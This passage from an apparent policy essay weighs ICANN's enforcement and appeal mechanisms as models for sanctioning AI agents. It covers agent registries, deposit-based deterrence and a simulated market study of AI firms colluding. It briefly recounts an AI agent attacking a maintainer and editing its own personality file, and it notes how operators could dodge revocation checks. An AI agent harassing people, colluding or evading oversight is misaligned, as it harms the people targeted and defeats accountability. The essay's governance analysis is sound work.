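Nosyk and colleagues found much less phishing where contact details were checked before purchase, which lends some support to the demand for earlier verification. Registries and registrars had been sceptical about rules for bulk registration. After hearing from them in 2023, a GNSO team concluded that the subject was not ready for binding policy, partly because nobody had clearly defined "bulk" and other customer checks seemed more effective.

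Christian Dawson, who leads i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, responded to the Interisle study in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, arguing that a blocklist entry is not enough evidence for suspension. An email provider can block a name on moderate suspicion because it can easily correct a mistake, but suspension affects everything under the name and is hard to reverse in practice. Dawson also points out that a legitimate subdomain provider can appear in Interisle's counts because of one bad customer. Suspending the provider's domain on that basis could repeat the mooo.com case.

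This is a strong objection to suspending names automatically because they are on a list, but a weaker one to using the lists to decide which registrars to investigate. Karl Auerbach (2026), who compares blocklist entries to hearsay, accepts that they might help identify registrations that need a closer look. Dawson, too, considers Interisle's work on bulk registration useful to ICANN's policy discussions.

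### Why an accurate detector can suspend mostly innocent names

Suppose a registrar manages 1,000,000 names, of which 0.5% are abusive. Its software catches 95% of abusive names and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and the registrar suspends every name the software flags.

| | Suspended | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive names | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate names | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

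About two-thirds of the suspensions are wrong, even though the software misjudges only 1% of legitimate names. Legitimate names outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, so 1% of them is about twice the number of all abusive names.

A smaller share of suspensions would be wrong if the registrar checked only names that are more likely to be abusive. If 10% of a million new names were abusive, as in Interisle's count, the same software would suspend 95,000 abusive names and 9,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one suspension in eleven would be wrong. Registrars therefore have good reason to begin with new registrations or with names linked to confirmed abuse. Even linked names can be harmless, though. DNSRF's *Bulk Registrations Uncovered* describes 47 shop-themed names that someone, apparently a domain trader, registered together under .click, none of which had appeared on an abuse blocklist.

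### What review, notice and reversal change

Human review reduces the number of mistakes but takes time. In the example with 0.5% abuse, suppose reviewers clear 90% of the flagged legitimate names and mistakenly clear 4% of the flagged abusive ones. The registrar then suspends 995 legitimate names instead of 9,950, and 4,560 abusive ones instead of 4,750. At ten minutes each, the 14,700 reviews would take 2,450 hours. A phishing campaign could end while its name was still waiting for review.

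A registrar can save reviewers' time by acting automatically only when the evidence is very strong. ISPCP's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* describes a system with five levels of evidence, in which only the strongest leads to automatic action. Weaker cases go to review, and the system records each decision. How many innocent people this protects depends on how often the evidence rated strongest is wrong.

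Advance notice lets registrants supply information that the registrar may not have. If half of the 9,950 innocent registrants replied and the registrar accepted their explanations, 4,975 names would avoid suspension without any other review. But if the registrar allowed 48 hours, as Nominet does for most police requests, most phishing campaigns would be over before it acted. Notice works better in disputes about counterfeit goods or copyright, because the sites involved tend to stay up longer. It also works only if someone reads the reply, and itch.io says its registrar did not read the one it sent.

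Reversing wrongful suspensions quickly limits the damage, though it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. If each of the 9,950 wrongful suspensions lasted two days, as at mooo.com, the registrants would lose a total of 477,600 hours of service. If each lasted two hours, slightly longer than the zoom.us outage, they would lose 19,900 hours. Zoom's registrar and the registry both worked to restore its domain that quickly, but the owner of a small website can't count on the same help.

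## ICANN's limits, its appeals and the charge of capture

A registrar can write its own terms of service and suspend customers who break them, but ICANN has much less power over how a domain name is used. Section 1.1(c) of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) bars it from imposing rules and restrictions on "services that use the Internet's unique identifiers", which include domain names, or on the content those services carry. The exception is for rules within ICANN's express mission, which is to keep the identifier systems stable and secure.

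### The dispute over content rules

In the 2012 round of new top-level domains, ICANN's contracts with registries included "public interest commitments". According to *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture*, governments asked for provisions on content after the round had begun, and ICANN added them in response without using its consensus process.

For the next round, a GNSO working group wanted to let applicants offer similar promises, called registry voluntary commitments. These could include limits on the content of websites under the new domain, and an applicant could use them to win over objectors. For example, governments might accept a domain named after a drug if the registry promised to stop registrants from selling the drug where it was illegal.

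The board doubted that ICANN's bylaws allowed it to enforce such promises, and in October 2023 it ordered a consultation. According to ICANN's *PICs/RVCs Community Consultation* (2024), most of the groups that replied opposed changing the bylaws, but for opposite reasons:

- The groups for business users and intellectual property owners wanted ICANN to accept and enforce content commitments, and thought the bylaws already allowed it to.
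- ICANN At-Large also wanted ICANN to enforce them, and would accept a change to the bylaws if legal advice required one.
- Registries, registrars and noncommercial users wanted no content commitments in ICANN's contracts, so they saw nothing to change.

An amendment would have needed the consent of three of the five groups in the Empowered Community, the body to which ICANN answers. Murphy (2024) reported in *Jury still out on ICANN's content policing powers* that two groups declined to take a position even after ICANN's chair pressed them, and that a third, the governments, essentially opposed the change for the time being.

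On 8 June 2024, the board voted 14 to 0, with one abstention, to exclude content restrictions from registry commitments in the next round of contracts. According to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024), the board reasoned that anything ICANN agrees to in a contract must serve its mission, and that restricting what websites contain would rarely be necessary to keep the domain name system stable. The bylaws protect the standard contract terms of October 2016 from claims that they exceed that mission, but the board thought new commitments written for individual domains would differ too much from those terms to be protected. It also feared that a successful challenge to content commitments would have far-reaching effects on other contracts.

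Murphy reported that the commitments from 2012 stay in force and that registries can still make content rules outside their ICANN contracts. ICANN will not enforce those rules.

### Why ICANN could not leave the judging to someone else

The working group had suggested a way around the bylaws. An independent monitor would decide whether a registry had broken a content commitment, and ICANN would step in only if the registry ignored the monitor's instructions. Jeff Neuman defended a version of this plan in a comment on Murphy's article. He argued that ICANN would be applying a penalty the registry had agreed to in advance, without looking at any content itself. He added that UDRP panels already consider what is on a website, and that only ICANN can take a top-level domain away from a registry.

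The board was not persuaded, because ICANN would still write the restriction into a contract and punish breaches. It compared the plan to American free-speech law, which bars the government from getting private parties to censor for it. The comparison is only an analogy, since ICANN is not a government. The point about the contract is stronger, because the bylaws cover making rules as well as enforcing them.

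The same problem could arise if one body judged AI agents and another punished them. An outside judge can supply expertise and independence, but the body imposing the penalty still needs the authority to do so. A new institution could write that authority into its founding documents, whereas ICANN would have had to persuade its community to change its existing ones.

### How the limit would apply to AI agents

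An AI agent that people reach through a domain name appears to be a service that uses the internet's identifiers, so ICANN probably could not make rules about how it treats people, beyond the existing duties on DNS abuse. This is an inference from the bylaws and from a decision about websites, and someone might still argue successfully that some kinds of agent misconduct threaten the domain name system itself. ICANN would have even less power over an agent that works only through accounts on other companies' platforms, because such an agent has no domain name to suspend.

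ICANN would have more freedom to enforce rules about who may register a name. The board does not regard eligibility requirements as content restrictions, so a registry could promise in its contract to accept only operators who had proved their identity. A promise about how those operators' agents behave would be much harder to include, which limits what applicants for .agent can offer.

### Asking the board to think again

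Someone who believes ICANN has treated them wrongly can file a reconsideration request. They must show that ICANN materially harmed them and that it broke its own policies or bylaws, ignored material information or relied on false information. A committee of the board considers the request. Murphy (2022) points out that the committee's members are some of the same directors whose resolutions people complain about, that the same lawyers advise them, and that requests rarely succeed.

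ICANN received six requests between October 2021 and September 2022, according to ICANN's *2022 Annual Report on Accountability Mechanisms* (2022). The committee dismissed four without a full review, the requester withdrew one, and one was still pending. One of the four dismissed requests came from Bryan Ealba, who disagreed with how ICANN's compliance department had handled his abuse complaint. The committee decided he had not alleged any material harm to himself. Another came from the drug company Zydus, which wanted ICANN to overturn a UDRP decision. The committee replied that ICANN's board and staff play no part in UDRP cases.

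ICANN's board rejected two reconsideration requests on 8 March 2026. CADE Project's *ICANN Board rejects reconsideration requests in domain dispute cases* reports that the board upheld the compliance department's decisions in both.

Many of these requests may have had no chance of succeeding. According to ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia about ICANN, most requests about new top-level domains failed at least partly because they disputed the substance of a decision, while the process covers only procedure. But a registrant or a phishing victim is likely to care about the substance.

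ICANN also has an Ombuds, an independent official who hears complaints about unfair treatment. The Ombuds is supposed to assess reconsideration requests before the committee does. Murphy reported in 2021 that companies suing ICANN over .hotel had counted 14 requests about new top-level domains since 2017, and found that the Ombuds had withdrawn from every one. Herb Waye, then the Ombuds, explained that he had to withdraw if he or a predecessor had ever taken a position on a similar issue. Someone who took a complaint to the Ombuds first could therefore lose his assessment when they later asked the board to reconsider.

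ICANN's Ombuds office handles few formal complaints. It opened 248 files in the year to June 2025, of which only 36 fell within its remit (Murphy, *Harassment down, bitchiness up at ICANN*, 2026). The office classes 78% of its cases as inquiries or collaborative problem-solving (ICANN Ombuds Office, *FY 2025 Year in Review*, 2026). The Ombuds can investigate and recommend a remedy but, according to the news site BTW Media, cannot reverse a board decision or award compensation.

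Since 2016, the Empowered Community's member groups have had a stronger power, which is to remove individual directors or recall the whole board. This could deter a board from defying most of the community, but it is little help to a single registrant with a grievance, who would need several large groups to take up the case.

### Independent review

In the Independent Review Process (IRP), a panel of arbitrators from outside ICANN decides whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. The claimant must have suffered direct harm. The panel may not replace a reasonable business decision with its own, and it cannot hear some kinds of dispute, including those over who runs a country-code domain.

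Claimants do much better here than in reconsideration. ICANNWiki lists 22 cases begun between 2008 and 2021. Panels had decided 15 of them by the end of 2022, and claimants had won 10 of those, at least in part. This record suggests that outside arbitrators find violations that the board does not find when it reviews itself. It does not mean that ICANN breaks its rules two-thirds of the time, because few companies would pay for a case they expected to lose.

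The table shows how long four of those victories took and what they cost, using figures from BTW Media and ICANNWiki.

| Dispute | From filing to main decision | Published costs |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | October 2013 to July 2015 | About $408,000 for the panel and administration |
| .amazon | March 2016 to July 2017 | ICANN reimbursed Amazon about $163,000 |
| .web | November 2018 to May 2021 | ICANN owed Afilias about $479,000 for its share of the costs, plus $450,000 in legal fees |
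| .org and .info price caps | February 2020 to December 2022 | About $856,000 for the panel and administration |

Most of these figures exclude the parties' own legal fees. Afilias, a registry company, described its case over .web as a "multi-million dollar arbitration". ICANN now normally pays for the panel, but each side still generally pays its own lawyers. A small charity or an individual registrant could hardly afford to bring such a case.

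The bylaws set a target of six months for a decision once the panel is in place. The second case over .web, for example, has taken far longer. Altanovo (formerly Afilias) filed it in July 2023. The panel was complete by March 2024 and held its main hearing in November 2025, but the case was still open in late June 2026.

In January 2025, the ICANN board's accountability committee expressed "significant concern" about the rising costs of the IRP. According to ICANN's *Board Accountability Mechanisms Committee (BAMC) Activities Report* (2025), the committee thought the IRP no longer seemed to provide the efficient and cost-effective review it was meant to. As the defendant, ICANN has an interest in cheaper cases, but claimants have the same complaint.

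### What winning changed for .africa and .amazon

DotConnectAfrica, a company founded by Sophia Bekele, applied to run .africa, as did a rival backed by the African Union. Governments advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped evaluating it.

In July 2015, the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's articles and bylaws. According to ICANNWiki, the violations included accepting the governments' advice without following a neutral and fair procedure. The panel recommended that ICANN hold off on giving .africa to the rival and let DotConnectAfrica's application continue. A week later, the board accepted the findings and restarted the evaluation.

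The review panel gave DotConnectAfrica another chance at evaluation, but could not undo the delay or decide who should run .africa, which eventually went to the rival. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele says the case turned up evidence of staff misconduct that no court ever examined. Her lawyers had told the panel that the company had no other forum, and this argument later kept the company from getting a trial.

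Amazon's case was also about how much weight ICANN should give governments. Eight South American countries that share the Amazon region objected to the company running .amazon. The board rejected the application after ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee issued consensus advice against it.

In July 2017, a majority of the panel found that the board had deferred completely to the governments when it should have used its own judgment. The board had also failed to explain its decision, and the committee had given Amazon no chance to submit a written statement. The panel did not accept Amazon's claim that ICANN had treated it differently from other applicants. The decision required the board to consider the application again but did not award Amazon the domain.

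The board put .amazon back on the path to approval in October 2018. It then rejected a reconsideration request from the eight countries' treaty organisation and another from Colombia, Murphy reported. Amazon offered to let the organisation block culturally sensitive names, and eventually got the domain. Winning the review helped Amazon, although a company with less money might not have lasted through the years of argument that followed.

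Both panels objected to the board treating governments' advice as decisive. A body that sanctioned AI agents would probably receive similar advice about agents that governments disliked. It would need a duty to reach and explain its own decisions, and agents' operators would need a way to enforce that duty.

### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit, owns Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. In 2019, ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed the cap on what the registry could charge registrars for .org names. More than 3,700 people and organisations had commented on this and a parallel renewal, and Murphy describes a deluge of complaints about the price caps. The registrar Namecheap asked ICANN to reconsider, and EFF filed a separate request about new trademark protections in the contract. ICANN's board rejected both requests that November. Avri Doria,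 a director, argued that the content of the comments mattered, not their number.

The same month, the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. Non-profits that used .org names campaigned against the sale because the new owner would have a reason to raise prices and the freedom to do so. The contract gave ICANN a say over a change of control. California's attorney general, who oversees non-profits based in the state, urged ICANN to refuse, and the board withheld its consent on 30 April 2020.

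The board therefore stopped the sale under pressure from campaigners and an official with legal power over ICANN. The independent review process did not stop it. Namecheap had asked for an emergency order to prevent ICANN from approving the sale, but the arbitrator refused. ICANN then argued that its decision not to approve the sale had made Namecheap's claims about it moot, and the panel dismissed them.

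Namecheap continued its case over the price caps and won in December 2022, when the panel found that ICANN's decision was inconsistent with its bylaws. The ruling did not restore the caps. Namecheap filed a second case over the same contracts in September 2024, and ICANN (2024) replied that the company was asking for more than a panel had authority to order.

### Has anyone captured ICANN?

Critics say that ICANN is controlled by the companies it should restrain, or by one group of participants. Registries and registrars are the obvious suspects because they negotiate the contracts that bind them and help make policy for generic domains. If the GNSO's council approves a policy by a large enough majority, ICANN's board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors decide it is against the interests of ICANN or its community.

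The removal of the .org price cap favoured a registry over its customers, which supports the charge of capture. ICANN's handling of a merger between the registry companies Donuts and Afilias in December 2020 also looks bad. A rival complained that the board discussed the deal privately and published no reasons for allowing it. Verisign secretly financed the winning bid of $135 million for .web. In the first .web case, a panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by failing to decide whether this was cheating, and Verisign now has the contract.

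Other decisions went against registries and registrars. ICANN blocked the .org sale and closed a registrar that sheltered phishers. The industry is also divided, since Namecheap sued over higher registry prices and Afilias wanted .web for itself. Even the 2024 decision on content, which registries and registrars had wanted, is weak evidence of capture, because noncommercial users wanted it too and had raised the possibility of legal action if ICANN decided otherwise. Milton Mueller complained in a comment on Murphy's report that the noncommercial users deserved more credit, because they had pointed out the threat to free speech.

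Trademark owners have had mixed results. They nearly always win UDRP cases, but they lost the argument over content commitments.

The review panels concluded that governments had too much influence over .africa and .amazon. Governments also got content provisions into the 2012 contracts without the usual process. But ICANN later moved .amazon forward over the objections of eight countries. In June 2024, the board ruled out content commitments and announced at the same meeting that it intended to depart from governments' advice on auctions for new domains.

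Money affects participation in a less visible way. A company can pay its staff to attend meetings for years, while most individual users cannot spare the time. ICANN pays for some volunteers to travel, which helps but also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the organization. Choosing who gets this money can also cause disputes. ICANN's *2024 Reconsideration Requests* (2024) lists a challenge, soon withdrawn, to how At-Large was selecting funded travellers for a meeting.

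On the evidence, ICANN looks more like a system in which different organised groups win on different issues than one controlled by a single group. That still leaves people with no organised group behind them poorly represented. ICANN's regular reviews of its own accountability should help them, but in May 2025 the board postponed the next one. ATRT3 Implementation Shepherds' *Reconsideration Request* (2025), written by people following up on the previous review, asked the board to reverse that decision.

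### What participants think of ICANN

Bekele says the review cases prove that the label "multistakeholder" can hide capture, and argues that AI governance should not copy ICANN. She has direct experience but is not neutral, because she founded a company that won its review and still lost its domain. Her account of the other cases also needs checking. She says the .persiangulf case ended in January 2026 because the claimant no longer existed, but ICANNWiki records that the claimant won it in 2016.

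Her article replied to Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who has held several roles at ICANN. Mok answered that he did not see ICANN as a model for AI governance either. His point was that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning, however imperfectly, and AI governance had not. CircleID (2023) published a more favorable assessment, praising ICANN for making policy openly and by consensus and calling the result "not perfect, but still an impressive effort".

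The best evidence on how people see ICANN comes from *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021). Jongen and Scholte interviewed 467 insiders in 2018 and 2019, including all 30 people who had served on the board since 2015. They also interviewed 62 people who worked on internet governance but did not take part in ICANN. Everyone rated their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

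| Group | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 3.11 |
| Board members | 3.00 |
| Academics | 2.79 |
| Government | 2.58 |
| Domain name industry | 2.45 |
| Technical experts | 2.42 |
| Other business | 2.39 |
| Civil society | 2.39 |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 |

The domain name industry rated ICANN almost the same as civil society did, and government participants rated it slightly higher. The differences between these sectors were too small to be statistically reliable. If the industry controlled ICANN, one might expect it to be much happier with ICANN than everyone else. Insiders had more confidence in ICANN than in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency run by governments, which they rated at 1.50. They had the most confidence in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards and which they rated at 3.14.

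But confidence is a poor measure of power, because people may trust an institution in which they have little influence. Those who gave up on ICANN years ago were also unlikely to be in the sample. About 41% of the ordinary participants the researchers contacted agreed to an interview. Participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America were somewhat more confident in ICANN than those from Europe and North America, who form a large majority at meetings. Jongen and Scholte suggest this may be because ICANN has spent money supporting people from underrepresented regions. Political and business leaders in South Africa and the Philippines, whom ICANN had not courted, had much less confidence in it.

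*Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, found that participants see large differences in power at ICANN and often consider them a problem. More recently, Elizabeth Field, the current Ombuds, wrote that barriers to meaningful participation and power-sharing were undermining trust in the multistakeholder model (Field (2026), in *ICANN Ombuds Office Releases FY25 Annual Report*). Her evidence comes from people who brought cases to her office, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

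In a parallel survey of 860 leaders outside this circle, in politics, business, the media and other fields, about half did not know how much confidence they had in ICANN or did not answer. Jongen and Scholte left the general public out of their research because so few people have heard of ICANN.

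## What can be revoked from an AI agent, and whether revocation works

A phishing site usually stops working when it loses its domain name, because victims reach it through that name. An AI agent can lose its name and keep operating, because it can contact people itself. An agent relies on things that different companies control, and anyone who wants to stop it has to decide which of those things to take away.

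### What an agent can still do after each loss

| What the operator loses | Who can take it away | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Registrar or registry | Run as before, contact people and use its accounts on other sites |
| Certificate | The authority that issued it | Deal with anyone who does not check certificates |
| Registry listing | The registry, or a search service that draws on it | Approach others itself and serve customers who already have its address |
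| Model access | The company that runs the model | Resume with another provider's model or a downloaded one |
| Hosting | The owner of the machine | Resume on another machine from a saved copy |
| Payment account | A bank, card company or payment service | Do anything that costs nothing, or pay by another route |
| Deposit | Whoever holds the money | Everything it did before |

Losing a name, certificate or listing changes how others treat an agent but doesn't change its software. These penalties should work best on agents that need strangers to find and trust them, such as those that sell a service. They would have done little to MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because it went to other people's projects uninvited.

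Cutting off the model or the host stops an agent at once, but only until its operator moves it to another one. Payment is harder to cut off if the agent uses cryptocurrency. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 560 code repositories for two Ethereum account designs that can put programmed limits on an agent's spending, one of which lets an operator grant authority and later withdraw it. Only two repositories mentioned either design. Most agents pay from the operator's own wallet or hold the wallet's key themselves, and an agent with a key can keep spending after a bank closes its operator's account.

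Forfeiting a deposit costs the operator money it cannot recover by moving to another company, but does not restrict the agent.

### The Agent Name Service

Some of these penalties need a registry that gives agents names or credentials. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed a directory of agents with certificates, which are digital files that let software confirm an agent's identity. They wanted an authority "similar to ICANN" to register parts of each agent's name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, instead base each agent's name on a domain name that the agent's owner already holds. Their proposal is a technical draft whose six-month term ended on 15 October 2026. Its lead author works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names.

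Registration works as follows:

1. The company hosting an agent asks a registration authority to register it, for example as version 1.5.0 at support.example.com.
2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, by having it place a code in the domain's records or on its website.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate that names both the domain and the software version. An ordinary website certificate covers the domain as a whole.
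4. The authority enters the registration in a public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to alter or remove an earlier entry.
5. The company adds records to its domain that point to the log entry.

Every change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, a new certificate and a new log entry. These records prove which version the owner declared and when, but not which code is running. Courtney and colleagues leave verifying the running code for future work. An operator who switched models as freely as Rathbun's operator did could keep the old certificate by not reporting the change.

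Revocation is permanent. The authority invalidates the certificates and records this in the log. The draft provides for revocation when an owner retires an agent, when control of the domain changes, or when the domain keeps failing the ownership check. If a registrar suspended the domain for phishing, the domain would probably keep failing that check, so the Agent Name Service would inherit some of the domain system's enforcement without judging anything itself.

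The authority can also suppress an agent, which means that search services that follow the log drop it from their results. Suppression is reversible. Independent monitors compare the agent's live records with the log and publish any mismatch, with proof. The authority may not act on a single monitor's report. If enough monitors agree, it repeats the check itself and publishes a suppression notice.

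None of these grounds for revocation concerns how the agent behaves. Courtney and colleagues say the authority answers only the question "Who are you?" and leave outside auditors and reputation services to judge whether an agent is well run or honest. An agent that defamed somebody from its registered domain, while running its declared version, would keep its certificate.

There is a good case for this restraint, because an authority that checks only domains and certificates needs no investigators and gives governments and companies less reason to lobby it. But a person harmed by a registered agent would have nobody to decide their complaint. The draft lists dispute arbitration as a subject for a later paper.

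### OpenAgenet and ERC-8004

OpenAgenet looks more like the chain of companies that handles domain names. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a system in which registrars accept agent registrations, a central "root platform" verifies and publishes them, and discovery services index them so that others can search for agents. Governance votes on a blockchain determine which registrars and discovery services may take part. The root platform enforces these decisions by refusing new submissions from suspended registrars. Agents the registrar submitted earlier can stay listed if other evidence supports their records, much as customers of a registrar suspended by ICANN keep their domain names.

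OpenAgenet's public log shows five suspensions, all on 4 June 2026 and each lasting about 30 seconds. The official registrar and the official discovery service were among those suspended. These suspensions look like tests, so they are evidence that the suspension mechanism works, but they provide little evidence of how the system would handle a registrar that disputed the charge.

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone with a wallet can register an agent, and the standard gives no central party the power to delete the record. A person harmed by an agent can add feedback to a separate reputation registry, and others can refuse to deal with the agent, but neither action removes its identity record.

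| | Agent Name Service | OpenAgenet | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register an agent | Anyone who controls a domain name | Anyone accepted by an authorised registrar and the root platform | Anyone with a wallet |
| Main sanction | The authority revokes a certificate or suppresses a listing | A vote suspends or revokes a registrar or discovery service | Other users leave bad feedback |
| Typical reason | The records no longer match or the domain has changed hands | Whatever the voters decide | Whatever the users decide |

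ERC-8004 has by far the most measured use. Between its launch in January 2026 and 1 September, Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 pieces of feedback, which came from only 21,872 addresses. On Gnosis, a single address had written all the feedback. If a few people can produce most of the feedback, an operator can probably buy or fake a good reputation, and a rival can fake a bad one.

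An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, along with the reputation attached to it. The Agent Name Service makes such a sale harder, because the authority rechecks who controls the domain at every renewal and version change, and must revoke the old registration if it finds that the domain has a new owner.

### How others learn of a revocation

When a registry puts a domain name on hold, the name stops working for everyone once saved copies of its address expire, and visitors don't have to check anything. Revoking an agent's credential, by contrast, affects only those who check whether it has been revoked.

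The Agent Name Service leaves the level of checking to the software that deals with an agent. The lowest level, Bronze, covers only the ordinary website certificate. Silver also compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and Gold adds a check of the public log. Two companies dealing with the same agent may therefore reach different conclusions about it.

Suppose a company's payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and the authority revoked the invoicing agent's registration an hour ago. If the payment agent checks the current log entry, it will find the revocation and can stop. If it checks only the website certificate, it may go ahead, because that certificate belongs to the whole domain and can stay valid while another version of the invoicing agent is still registered.

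Software can miss a revocation even when it checks carefully. An agent may present a receipt proving that its registration entered the log, which the other side can verify without contacting the log. The receipt does not show whether the registration has since been revoked, so the other side also has to check the identity certificate's current status. The draft's target is to update that status within five minutes of a revocation. If the log is unreachable, the draft's rules call for the software to fall back to the Silver checks and record that it did so. This lets business continue during an outage, but it also gives a dishonest operator a reason to block access to the log.

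OpenAgenet is more cautious. Its discovery services are supposed to mark results that may be out of date, and a caller should confirm an agent's status before using it. When a node cannot establish whether a registrar is still authorised, it should refuse new high-risk actions. The published configuration checks for new governance decisions every ten seconds, so delays should be short when everything works. But these refusals could stop many honest agents from doing business because of a fault they did not cause.

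Most operators will probably use whichever of these levels of checking is the default in their agent software, so the makers of that software will greatly influence whether revocation has any effect.

### What Shambaugh knew about the operator, and when

A credential is also of limited use if nobody knows who operates the agent. For six days after the attack in February 2026, Shambaugh knew only the agent's account name and its public activity, which was enough to report the account but not to identify its operator. Even after the operator came forward anonymously and the agent went quiet, Shambaugh still did not know the operator's legal name. Nobody could have stopped the operator from starting another agent the next day under a different name.

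An agent registry would have given Shambaugh limited help. An entry in the Agent Name Service would have led him to a domain name, and from there to a registrar holding contact details that might be false. The service accepts an official identifier for the organisation behind an agent but does not require one. An ERC-8004 entry would have given him a wallet address. The operator could also have ignored both systems, because GitHub did not ask agents for a credential. A registry can withhold something valuable only if the sites where agents act require registration.

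Working out who was to blame is a separate problem from finding the operator. Records from the model providers might have shown whether the operator had ordered the attack, but they were split among several companies. A dated log of versions could have helped with a smaller question by narrowing down when the two combative lines entered the agent's personality file, if every change to that file had required a new registration. But the agent could edit the file itself, so it might have needed a new certificate for every edit.

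An investigator would want records of at least three things: who registered the agent, what instructions it received, and what it did on each site. Agent registries so far mainly cover registration.

### When starting again costs $15

Even fast, accurate revocation may not deter an operator who can cheaply return under a new name. Suppose an operator makes an extra $200 a day by having an agent cheat people. Each day, the agent has a 10% chance of being caught and having its registration revoked. Registering again costs $15.

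On average, the operator cheats for ten days before getting caught and makes $2,000 in that time. Losing the registration then costs $15, which is too little to deter the operator by itself.

Now suppose the registry also requires a deposit, which the operator forfeits on revocation. Let *g* be the daily gain from cheating, *p* the daily chance of getting caught, *c* the cost of re-entry and *B* the deposit. Cheating no longer pays when the expected daily loss is at least as large as the daily gain:

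*p*(*c* + *B*) ≥ *g*

With the numbers above, 0.1 × ($15 + *B*) must be at least $200. The deposit therefore has to be at least $1,985. The amount depends heavily on how quickly someone catches the agent:

| Daily chance of getting caught | Average time until caught | Smallest deposit that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | $385 |
| 10% | 10 days | $1,985 |
| 2% | 50 days | $9,985 |

A registry that is better at detecting cheating can therefore require smaller deposits. If it caught half of all cheating agents each day, it could require a deposit about a fifth as large as it would need if it caught 10%.

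The calculation assumes that the operator cares only about money and cannot withdraw the deposit just before a complaint arrives. To prevent such a withdrawal, a registry would have to hold the deposit for some time after an operator leaves. The calculation also covers only one agent. If a single deposit covered ten agents that each made $200 a day and lost their registrations together, it would have to be about ten times as large.

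Making the operator wait before registering again would not solve the problem. Someone with no other business would still make $2,000 before each $15 loss, only less often. A waiting period deters an operator more if they also run an honest service, because that income stops too.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a large community in which people meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can return under a new name whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly until they have built a reputation. If members treated newcomers as well as everyone else, a cheat would lose nothing by returning under a new name.

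This protects the community but disadvantages honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement in their model can produce much more cooperation. They also considered an entry fee, which would let members trust newcomers from the start but shut out people who expected to gain little from joining.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest operators than a fee. An honest operator who paid a $2,000 registration fee would lose all of it, while one who left a $1,985 deposit would lose only the interest, about $99 a year at 5%.

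### The cost to privacy and small operators

A large company would barely notice a deposit of $1,985. A student experimenting with an agent might give up, and a small firm with 50 agents would have to set aside $99,250. Some honest students and small firms could not raise the money.

Mistaken revocations would make deposits even more expensive. If a registry wrongly revoked an honest agent once every 1,000 days on average and kept the deposit, the expected loss, including the cost of re-entry, would be $2 a day, or $730 a year, which is much more than the lost interest. Any deposit scheme would therefore need an appeal process that could return the money. The registry also should not be allowed to keep forfeited deposits as income, because it would then profit from its own errors.

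A registry could set smaller deposits for agents that can do less harm. An agent that only summarises public documents has little opportunity to make $200 a day by cheating, whereas one that handles payments has plenty. Somebody would have to check that an agent stayed within its category, which brings back the problem of unreported changes.

Identity checks deter in a different way, by making it hard to get a second name. There is some evidence that this works for domain names, as Nosyk and colleagues found much less phishing at registrars that verified an email address or phone number before purchase. But criminals can get more addresses and numbers. Stronger checks, such as passports or company records, would create a list of who runs which agents, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. Someone using an agent to investigate a powerful company, or to publish under a repressive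 government, would have good reason to stay off that list.

Friedman and Resnick described a compromise in which each person gets one free pseudonym that they cannot replace. The issuer checks each person's identity but uses encryption so that it cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. A record of bad behaviour then stays with the person without exposing their name. However, someone whose pseudonym was wrongly revoked could not start again with a new one, and criminals could pay other people to obtain pseudonyms for them.

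Shen and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 use deposits or proof that each registrant is a distinct person. Its registrations are inflated in two ways. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people creating wallets in bulk to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5. Limiting registrations per address would do nothing about the pattern on BNB Chain. Checking personhood would do little about the one on Avalanche, because one real person can register many agents. Shen and colleagues think fees would fail against the Avalanche pattern too. That seems too pessimistic if each agent required a large deposit, because dozens of registrations would then be expensive for anyone.

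### Fines in a simulated market

The deterrence sum assumes that the operator responds to penalties, but agents might also respond if they can anticipate them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms, each run by an AI model. In every round, the firms decided how much of each of two products to make, and higher output lowered prices. They could not talk to each other but could see past prices, quantities and profits.

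Firms in such a market can collude by splitting it, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition. The researchers graded collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with what ordinary competition would produce. They tried three models, both against themselves and against each other, under three sets of rules:

- No rules against collusion.
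- A written ban in each agent's instructions, with no penalty.
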